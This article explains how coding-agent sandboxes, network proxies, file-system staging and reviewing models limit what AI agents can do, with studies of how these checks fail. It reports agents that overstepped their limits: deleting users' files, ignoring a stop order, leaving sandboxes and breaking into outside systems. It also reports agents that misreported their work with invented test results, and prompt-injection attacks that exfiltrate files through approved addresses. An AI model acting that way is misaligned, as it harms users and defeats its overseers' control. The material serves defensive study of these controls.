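This doesn't protect the set-up phase. A malicious package that runs code during installation would have access to both the secrets and the network. The split also means the agent can't download a package it finds it needs halfway through, unless the user has turned on internet access for the agent phase.

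### Why file limits need network limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to limit both files and the network, because a gap in one undermines the other. With open network access, even a read-only agent can leak data. If the agent can write anywhere, it can change a file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access, such as a script that starts whenever the user opens a terminal.

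Claude Code limits network access in much the same way as file access. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside. It can reach the outside only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy checks each requested site's name against an allowlist, which starts empty. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.

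Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, have no network connection. This is inconvenient for a developer whose tests need a database, but it would also make it harder for the shop's agent to alter the live database from inside the sandbox, even if it found the password in a file.

Codex has two network settings. One gives commands network access, and the other, `network_proxy`, restricts that access to listed sites. If only the first is on, every command has unrestricted access. Turning on `network_proxy` alone has no effect because the network stays off. When both are on, a rule that blocks a site always overrides one that allows it.

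An allowlist of sites is a coarse control. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the site's name and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A developer who allows `github.com` so that the agent can download code also lets it upload her files to someone else's account. Anthropic also warns that a program in the sandbox may be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

An outsider reported that Cowork could leak files through Anthropic's own API. Cowork needed access to the API, which also accepts file uploads, so an attacker's instructions could lead Claude to upload a user's files to another customer's account. The sandbox allowed this, as designed, because the traffic went to an approved address.

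Anthropic had thought of the list as places Claude may contact, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It therefore added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes on requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the machine's own session token. Claude can still reach the service but can't use it with someone else's account.

Claude Code's web version applies the same idea to Git. The real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the agent's Git program logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, including which branch it is pushing to, before it adds the real credential. If the shop's owner had configured a separate branch for repairs, such a proxy would have refused the push to the live branch, but an allowlist containing `github.com` would have let it through.

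Claude Code can similarly protect other credentials on a user's own machine by showing sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real access key. A command that prints or copies the key reveals only the placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key only in requests to sites the user has approved. To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which Anthropic still describes as experimental.

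### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox still lets the agent damage the files inside it, and those changes can later cause harm outside it. Zed gives the example of a `Makefile`, a file of build commands. An agent can change it from inside the sandbox, and the changed commands run with the user's full access the next time the user builds the project in their own terminal. Some editors automatically run parts of a project's code when its files change, so the agent's code may run without the user starting it. Zed recommends reviewing the changes before committing them, but by then such an editor may already have run the code, so the user would need to turn that feature off beforehand.

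Isolation can also hide the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it keeps logs from the agent itself so that its security staff can reconstruct what the agent did.

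The sandbox may also not be running. If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed, and Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning in the command's output. This keeps the product usable but breaks Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must always be invoked. A company that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code to refuse to start without it.

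In Anthropic's experience, the parts it built itself have failed before the established ones. It says the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, while its own allowlist proxy failed in Cowork. In Claude Code, outsiders reported three flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026 that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's configuration.

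GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that an early version of the sandbox runtime didn't properly enforce the network limit if the user had configured no allowed sites. A user who meant to block every site could therefore have had no effective limit. Anthropic has released a fix.

These cases support Anthropic's advice to rely on mature components, which attackers have tested for years. But the cases all come from one company's products, and nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Mature components also have flaws. Zed notes that operating systems have a history of bugs in their security features, and gVisor's *Security Model* cites the exploitation of kernel bugs as the reason gVisor exists.

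Agents can also leave a sandbox without an attacker being involved. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models do this to complete a task. In reports on events that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

Users can check some of this themselves. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's sandbox restrictions and, on a Mac, can log what the sandbox blocked. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. The agent has to run the command, because commands that users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

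## What goes wrong when an agent can write to the user's own files?

When an agent runs outside a sandbox, its mistakes range from writing one wrong line in a settings file to emptying the home directory. The fullest evidence on these mistakes comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports and built a file system that lets the user undo what an agent has done.

### The 290 reports

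Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Their figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and their figures on causes from all 290.

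The researchers defined their labels by analysing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, so they could compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They checked the rest of its output by hand and refined the definitions as they went. The paper doesn't report how often the agent and the researchers agreed.

We can't tell from public reports how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm. Of the reports, 97 involve Claude Code and 61 involve Codex, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were quicker to complain. Many reports also rely on one person's account. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, for example, a user describes deletions that spread from a project's temporary files to personal folders, and no outsider has confirmed this.

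### What the agents damaged

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44% of the 207 reports. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files or replaced real data with generated data. Deletion accounted for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%.

In one of the deletions, Cowork copied 110 legal documents from a folder synced with Apple's iCloud. The files on the disk were empty placeholders for documents stored online, so the copies were empty too. Cowork then deleted the originals. Each step looks reasonable in a log. A folder that didn't allow deletion would have prevented the loss.

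In 42% of the reports, the harm extended outside the project to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have good reasons to go there, since package installers write to shared directories and many programs keep their settings in the home directory. One agent installing an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, which lost the configuration and access tokens of every other server. The remaining 58% of cases stayed inside the project, where a typical workspace sandbox allows writes, so even a perfect sandbox of that kind would not have prevented them.

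Agents were poor at noticing the harm they had done. In cases where the report shows how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in 11%. An agent's statement that a task went well is therefore weak evidence that the files are intact.

Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that record this, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. In the unnoticed cases, the agent had typically leaked a credential silently, and a security researcher reported it. Damage that nobody notices rarely produces a report, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher.

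An earlier version of the paper gives the same percentages. It bases the figures for the agent's reaction on 152 reports, the figures for the user's awareness on 201, and the 40% figure for permanent losses on 180.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user's approvals

One report can have several causes, so the counts below add up to more than 290.

| Source of the failure | What went wrong | Reports |
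|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | It took an action the user didn't want | 130 |
| | It didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | It followed instructions planted by an attacker | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | The user had approved all actions in advance | 80 |
| | The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

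The harness has the highest total partly because the researchers count both the model and the harness as causes when a model makes a mistake and a guardrail fails to stop it. The total doesn't show that harnesses start more accidents than models do.

In the reports of unwanted actions, the model most often pursued the wrong goal (76 reports). One user asked an agent to reorganise a folder and archive whatever didn't fit a category, and the agent deleted years of teaching materials. In 50 reports the model had the right goal but applied it too widely. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

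In 27 reports, the agent had a sound plan but made an error in the command. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command listed three project items to delete and then, by accident, `~/`, which is shorthand for the user's entire home directory and which the shell doesn't flag as a likely mistake.

Models ignored an instruction in 38 reports and lost one in 28. A long session eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, so the harness compresses the earlier conversation, and a rule such as "never delete anything in this folder" may disappear. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the rule is no longer in the text it receives.

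### Why the usual guardrails fail

Harnesses have three main ways to limit access to files: rules on their built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes.

Rules for an agent's built-in tools don't apply to shell commands, and this gap contributed to 77 reports. Removing the shell would close the gap, but then the agent couldn't run the project's tests or build its software.

Filters are meant to control the commands an agent runs in the shell. The harness compares the text of each command with a list of patterns and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. When the researchers examined them, Codex's list had 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and the list for Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, had 122.

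However, the text of a command doesn't determine what it does to files. Different commands can delete the same file, so blocking one of them doesn't prevent the deletion, and a longer list of blocked commands helps only with those someone has already thought of. A command such as `make` can also run whatever commands the project's `Makefile` specifies. Filters that missed the effect of a command contributed to 52 reports.

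A case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* shows that a command's text may not reveal its effect. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script to delete temporary files left by his agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and it did. The test's clean-up step then deleted the directory, because it used the same variable name as the test and the variable still held the directory's location. A filter that checked only the command that started the test would have found nothing to block.

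The article suggests that an automatic switch to an older model contributed to the accident. The newer model might have spotted the reused name, but nobody has tested this.

A sandbox avoids the problem with filters because the operating system checks each actual file access, but sandboxes have also blocked legitimate work, including test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off altogether. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which the sandbox either blocked too much or left open the area where the damage happened.

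They trace much of this to policies that someone has to set before the task begins. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-option prices. The agent was supposed to repair and test copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the folder that held the test copy, and the agent began by deleting the old folder.

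The old mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that stores no files of its own and leads to another folder. For example, if `D:\WIN` is a junction to `C:\WINNT\SYSTEM32`, a program that opens `D:\WIN\DRIVERS` actually opens `C:\WINNT\SYSTEM32\DRIVERS` (Russinovich, 2016, *Junction v1.07*). The mirror's junctions led to the developer's live files.

A program that empties a folder usually lists its contents, deletes the files, and does the same in each subfolder. When it enters a junction, it lists the files in the folder the junction points to. Their paths still begin with the mirror's name, so the files appear to be in the mirror, but each deletion removes a live file. A safe program deletes the junction itself without entering it.

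Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent had written its own clean-up script in Python, with a check to avoid following symbolic links. Windows treats symbolic links and junctions as different types of object, so the check missed the junctions.

This part of the account fits what programmers already knew about Python. A 2015–2016 discussion on Python's bug tracker notes that the standard test for a link does not identify a junction as one. Python's function for deleting a folder tree also used to follow junctions. Sun (2021), *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, confirms that Python's developers have since changed the function to treat junctions like symbolic links. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, but would probably have hesitated before running a new deletion script next to irreplaceable files.

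The script deleted 55,550 files. The agent was right to delete 7,332 of them, which belonged to the old mirror. The script removed more than 500 files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in.

The script also deleted most of the project's Git data. Git keeps the contents of saved versions in one part of its `.git` folder and an index of file names in another. The contents were gone and the index remained, with 7,221 entries, so Git could list the files but not restore them. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, "stop and read this. I broke something."

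The file counts, the timing and the description of the script all come from the developer, whose post has since disappeared from Reddit. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* says only that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. Outlets in several countries give the same figures, but they are retelling the developer's post, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Only the behaviour of junctions has independent support.

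If the account is right, a command filter would have been checking a Python script that cleaned up a test folder, which is what the developer had asked for. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the mirror would have stopped the damage if it checked each file's real location, but one that also allowed writes in the live project would have allowed every deletion.

### How YoloFS handles a deletion

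Zhong and colleagues propose putting the controls in the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. It handles every change to a file, whichever command caused it. Their YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits on top of the normal one and holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The researchers call this staging.

Suppose the shop's owner asks her agent to clear out old test reports. The project has a badly written clean-up command, `make clean`, which deletes `reports/old.txt` but also `src/dates.py`. The second file contains yesterday's fix to the date function, which she hasn't committed to Git.

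1. The agent requests `make clean`. The harness runs it through YoloFS, so every file access by the command and the programs it starts goes through YoloFS as well.
2. The command asks the system to delete both files. YoloFS leaves them on the disk, marks them as absent in a table in memory and writes two deletion records in a journal. To the agent and its commands, the files now appear to be gone.
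3. The command ends. YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal, and it shows the agent a list of what changed: two deleted files.
4. The agent sees that a clean-up of reports has removed source code, and it returns to the previous snapshot. YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild the earlier table, and both files reappear. The journal keeps a record of the failed attempt.
5. The agent now deletes only `reports/old.txt`. YoloFS again records the deletion without carrying it out.
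6. At the end of the session, the owner reviews the changes and finds one deletion. If she commits it, YoloFS deletes the real file. If she aborts, YoloFS discards the record and the disk stays as it was. The agent can't commit its own changes.

YoloFS handles overwriting in a similar way. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the changes there, leaving the original unchanged. When a command renames a file, YoloFS records only the new name, which avoids copying large files.

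If the 48,000-file clean-up had run on a Linux machine with YoloFS and followed a link into the live project in the same way, the agent would have received a list that included tens of thousands of deletions outside the mirror. All the originals would still have been on the disk.

Staging can't undo a leak, because the agent has already read the secret, so YoloFS also has access rules for files and folders. The user can allow access, allow only reads, block access, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. If a program tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file's location. The user can answer once or turn the answer into a lasting rule. If no answer comes in time, YoloFS denies access. The rules apply whichever command tries to open the file, so they don't share the weakness of command filters.

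### Tests of YoloFS

The researchers built 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive side effect. For example, a program that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. In some tasks, the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script. In three tasks, the command was a compiled program whose source code the agent didn't have.

Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same version of Claude Code with the same model noticed and undid the damage in eight. The researchers hadn't told it to look for destructive changes, so it seems to have caught them because it saw a list of changed files after each command.

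In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and Claude took this for a normal part of deployment. The changes stayed in staging, where a user could still have rejected them. But the user was played by a program with fixed answers, so the tests don't show whether a real person would have caught what the agent missed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made an unexpected deletion easy to spot. A person who faces thousands of changes at the end of a long session may accept them all without reading them.

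Other harnesses didn't reliably prevent the damage either. Copilot failed ten of the tasks. Codex's sandbox blocked the command every time, and Codex then asked whether to run it outside the sandbox. That request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so the researchers counted this outcome as neither a success nor a failure.

A second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 98% of them with its normal prompts and 99% with YoloFS, which cut the average number of times it needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, running without YoloFS in a sandbox that lets it write freely inside the project, completed all of the tasks and also needed the user 0.4 times per task.

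In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system except at the end, when it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

YoloFS only controls files on the user's machine. It can't hold back an email, an upload or a command that deletes a company's live database over the network. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account in February 2026. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real one it began to delete and archive hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop. Those emails were on Google's servers, so no file system on her computer could have staged the changes.

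### Git, snapshots and backups

Most users must rely on more ordinary ways to recover files. These differ in what they save and in whether the agent can damage the saved copy.

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses | Can the agent destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git on the same machine | Versions the user has committed | Uncommitted work, ignored files and anything outside the project | Yes, if it can write to the `.git` folder |
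| Git copy on a remote server | Versions the user has pushed | The same files, plus commits not yet pushed | Only with a credential that lets it rewrite or delete them |
| File-system snapshots, as in ZFS or Btrfs | A folder or disk as it was at one moment | Changes since the last snapshot | Usually only with administrator rights |
| Separate backup | Everything the backup covered | Work since the last backup | Only if it can write to the backup |
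| YoloFS | The state after each command in a session | Leaks and changes on other machines | No, as long as its commands run through YoloFS |

Git is the method programmers know best, but it isn't a full backup. It leaves out files that users tell it to ignore, often because they are very large or contain passwords, and those files are among the hardest to replace. In one of the 290 reports, an agent that was supposed to be testing ran a Git command that wiped out a day of the user's uncommitted work.

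File-system snapshots cover more, but restoring one undoes the user's changes as well as the agent's. If she returns her whole disk to its state at noon, she also loses the letter she wrote at one o'clock. ZFS and Btrfs, two file systems that support snapshots, store data in their own formats, so she would have to move her files to a new file system to use either.

Many harnesses have an undo function, but it may cover less than users expect. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's undo tracks changes made with its own editing tools, but not files that shell commands delete, move or copy. An earlier version of the study by Zhong and colleagues found the same limit in Cursor and Copilot. OpenCode and Gemini CLI kept a hidden Git copy instead, and Codex had no undo function at the time.

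Many Reddit users blamed the developer whose 48,218 files were deleted for having no remote copy. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) also stresses that a local Git repository is no substitute for an independent backup, because one destructive command can delete both the files and their history. A remote copy would have helped with recovery, but it would have restored only what the developer had uploaded, and it wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

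Guillemot had no daily backup either, but he recovered most of his data from several places, including Git and the logs of his agents' sessions. The logs held some of the lost work because the harness had recorded what the agents read and wrote.

Users still need a backup when an agent's changes are staged. Once the shop's owner has committed a deletion in YoloFS, the real file is gone, and if she approved it by mistake she needs a copy somewhere else. The agent shouldn't have write access to that copy, because a faulty clean-up command can also empty a backup disk that stays connected under the user's own account.

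## Who decides when an agent may cross its boundary?

When an agent requests an action its permissions don't cover, the decision can come from the user, a fixed rule or a second model that reviews the request. The user knows best what she wants, but she has to stop working to answer. A rule takes no effort to apply and always gives the same answer, but it doesn't account for the agent's reason for running a command. A reviewing model can compare the request with the user's instructions within seconds, but it is sometimes wrong. Claude Code and Codex both combine all three.

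### Claude Code's six permission modes

Claude Code's permission mode sets what the agent can do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a decision | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Reading | The user |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing files in the working directory, and common file commands there, including deletion | The user |
| `plan` | Reading | A reviewing model or the user decides on commands for exploring; the user must approve a plan before any edits |
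| `auto` | Reading, and editing most files in the working directory | A reviewing model |
| `dontAsk` | Read-only commands and whatever the user's rules allow | Nobody; Claude Code refuses everything else |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | The user, in a few cases such as a command to delete the home directory |

Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` for automated jobs and `bypassPermissions` only inside containers and virtual machines.

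Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in `auto` from 14 August. By September 2026, `auto` was the built-in default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users and administrators can choose a different default, but a project's settings file can't switch a session to `auto`.

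Fixed rules still apply in `auto` mode. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code checks the user's "deny" rules, and "ask" rules for particular commands, before the reviewing model receives a request. The model can't override either kind.

If the online shop's live site runs from a branch called `main`, the reviewer normally lets the agent push to it, after checking for problems such as leaked passwords. If the branch is called `production`, the reviewer treats the push as a possible deployment and judges it separately. An "ask" rule for `git push` prompts the owner whatever the branch is called. She could also tell the agent in conversation not to push until she has checked the work, and the reviewer would enforce that. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, so the limit can disappear when the harness shortens a long session.

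Rules can also be far too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run with any input, which is nearly as broad. In `auto`, Claude Code sets these broad rules aside, so the commands still go to the reviewer.

### How a reviewing model decides

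Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the decision.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The drawback is that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

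A vague request doesn't authorise every step that might help with it. "Clean up the repo" doesn't cover a force-push, which can overwrite the history of a shared copy of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

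Codex has a similar feature, but it reviews fewer actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent stays in the same sandbox, and a separate Codex agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as editing a file outside the workspace. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, the Codex reviewer can see tool results and occasionally makes its own read-only checks. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to any instructions planted in what it reads.

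OpenAI sorts the requests by risk:

- **Low and medium risk:** the action can go ahead if the policy allows it.
- **High risk:** the user must have given enough authorisation, and no rule may forbid the action.
- **Critical risk:** the reviewer denies the action.

Codex blocks the action if the review itself fails, for example because Codex can't interpret the reviewer's answer. The action also doesn't run if the review times out, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

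OpenAI uses a separate agent to review requests, although the main agent could in principle review its own. Claw Times quotes OpenAI's reason, which is that the main agent is optimised to complete the task and so is under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure is 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

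A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received in internal use, and counts this as evidence that the feature is usable. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they think it's unsafe.

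A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they stop it. Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding task, each tester got a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943.

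The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. They worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose their own files through a mistake, and people may take more care with their own projects. The drop over a session is still good evidence of fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the `auto` sessions. But users chose their own modes and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

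According to jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the use of automatic approval rises from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users shifting from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some of the change may reflect users setting up the product the way they like it. Stepping in also requires time, and the reported 103-second deletion left almost none.

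Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which should leave people with more attention for those that remain, but the figure doesn't show that their decisions improved.

All these figures on human approval come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in showing that automatic review works better.

### How much a reviewing model misses

Anthropic says the reviewer in auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. In these actions, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. The figure comes from 52 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, which either the employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

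Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. The full two-stage review wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of them, but it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage makes the product much less annoying but lets more overeager actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push.

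*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of that weakness, used 128 prompts for tasks such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job. The user's aim was always clear, but the prompts left open which items the agent could touch or how risky the job was. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the prompts led to 253 actions, and that auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that the researchers judged it should have blocked.

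| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by its employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

The last row is much worse partly because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit most project files without review, and editing some files can have the same effect as a blocked command. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did see, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The test measures how auto mode handles unclear instructions, so its miss rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

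Even a reviewer that understands the user's wishes perfectly can miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The agent and reviewer in the study ran on different models from the ones Anthropic uses for them, so the result doesn't directly measure the product as sold.

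The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a container before deciding whether to keep the changes. It saves a copy of the container and records what the command does. A reviewing model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the copy. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in review with Caper's, using the same models, the share of tasks in which harm occurred fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

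The same tests included YoloFS, which relies on the agent to undo harmful changes. Harm still occurred in 35.3% of those runs. The agent seems to be a less reliable judge of its own changes than a separate reviewer. Neither YoloFS nor Caper can undo effects on other machines.

Planted instructions are a separate problem. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in `auto`. This is probably due mostly to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with `bypassPermissions`. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

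### What miss rate is acceptable?

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is overeager and that the reviewer misses 17% of those. Over 10,000 actions:

- The agent attempts 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 overeager actions.
- The reviewer misses 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 of them, on average.
- It also wrongly blocks about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

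The reviewer therefore blocks about 48 actions, only eight of which are overeager. That is tolerable because after a false alarm the agent usually needs just one more attempt.

The permission tier determines whether 1.7 misses are tolerable. If the agent can write only to a project with a recent copy in Git, the owner may lose a few minutes restoring two files. If it can write to the shop's live database, one miss could erase customers' orders.

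Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a month. It would then make 120 overeager attempts a year, and about 20 would get past the reviewer. If every attempt affected the live shop and the owner would accept only one miss in ten years, the reviewer could miss no more than 1 attempt in 1,200. That miss rate is about 200 times lower than 17%.

She can get much closer by restricting access. If only 1% of the agent's actions can reach the live shop, the agent makes 1.2 overeager attempts there a year, and the same reviewer lets one through roughly every five years. This assumes that overeager actions are equally common everywhere, which may not be true.

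Repeated attempts raise the chance that a forbidden action gets through. If an agent tries one three times and the reviewer's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 43%. A reviewer will probably give similar answers to similar requests, which would lower that figure, but the added risk is still one reason to stop an agent after repeated blocks.

### Review and hard boundaries

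Anthropic argues that review isn't enough on its own, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail. A hard boundary limits the damage whatever the reviewer decides. OpenAI likewise says that Auto-review should complement good sandbox design and doesn't guarantee security.

There is also a good case against relying on boundaries alone. Anthropic points out that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and that work requiring network or host access breaks the isolation. A boundary also can't check whether a permitted action is what the user intended. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An account with permission to assign roles could have assigned either one, but auto mode detected that the role didn't match the request.

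These arguments support using both a sandbox and a reviewer, but Codex and Claude Code leave different gaps. Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so the agent can ruin files in the workspace without review. Claude Code's auto mode reviews most shell commands wherever they run, but it doesn't require a sandbox. Someone who keeps the default settings therefore has a reviewer but not the hard boundary that Anthropic says the reviewer needs.

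Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production themselves, but people in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if people see only a few prompts. The shop's owner could let the reviewer handle routine commands and write "ask" rules only for deployments and database changes, so that she gets one or two questions a day. She might read those carefully, but the study didn't test anyone in that position, and even its freshest testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

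## Why are changes to production systems ranked above changes to files?

Changes to production systems can harm people who never chose to use an agent and can't stop it. If an agent empties the shop owner's documents folder, she loses her own work, but if it empties the live shop's order database, customers wait for parcels that nobody knows to send.

An agent usually changes a production system by sending a request over the network with a credential, such as a password or an access token, which the server checks before it acts. A sandbox on the owner's laptop can block the request, but it can't limit what the server does once the request gets through. Many companies also install new code on their servers automatically, so a faulty edit can reach every customer within minutes. DAPLab argues that such failures can spread widely before anyone detects them, because the designers of these systems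 expected users who act slowly and with judgement.

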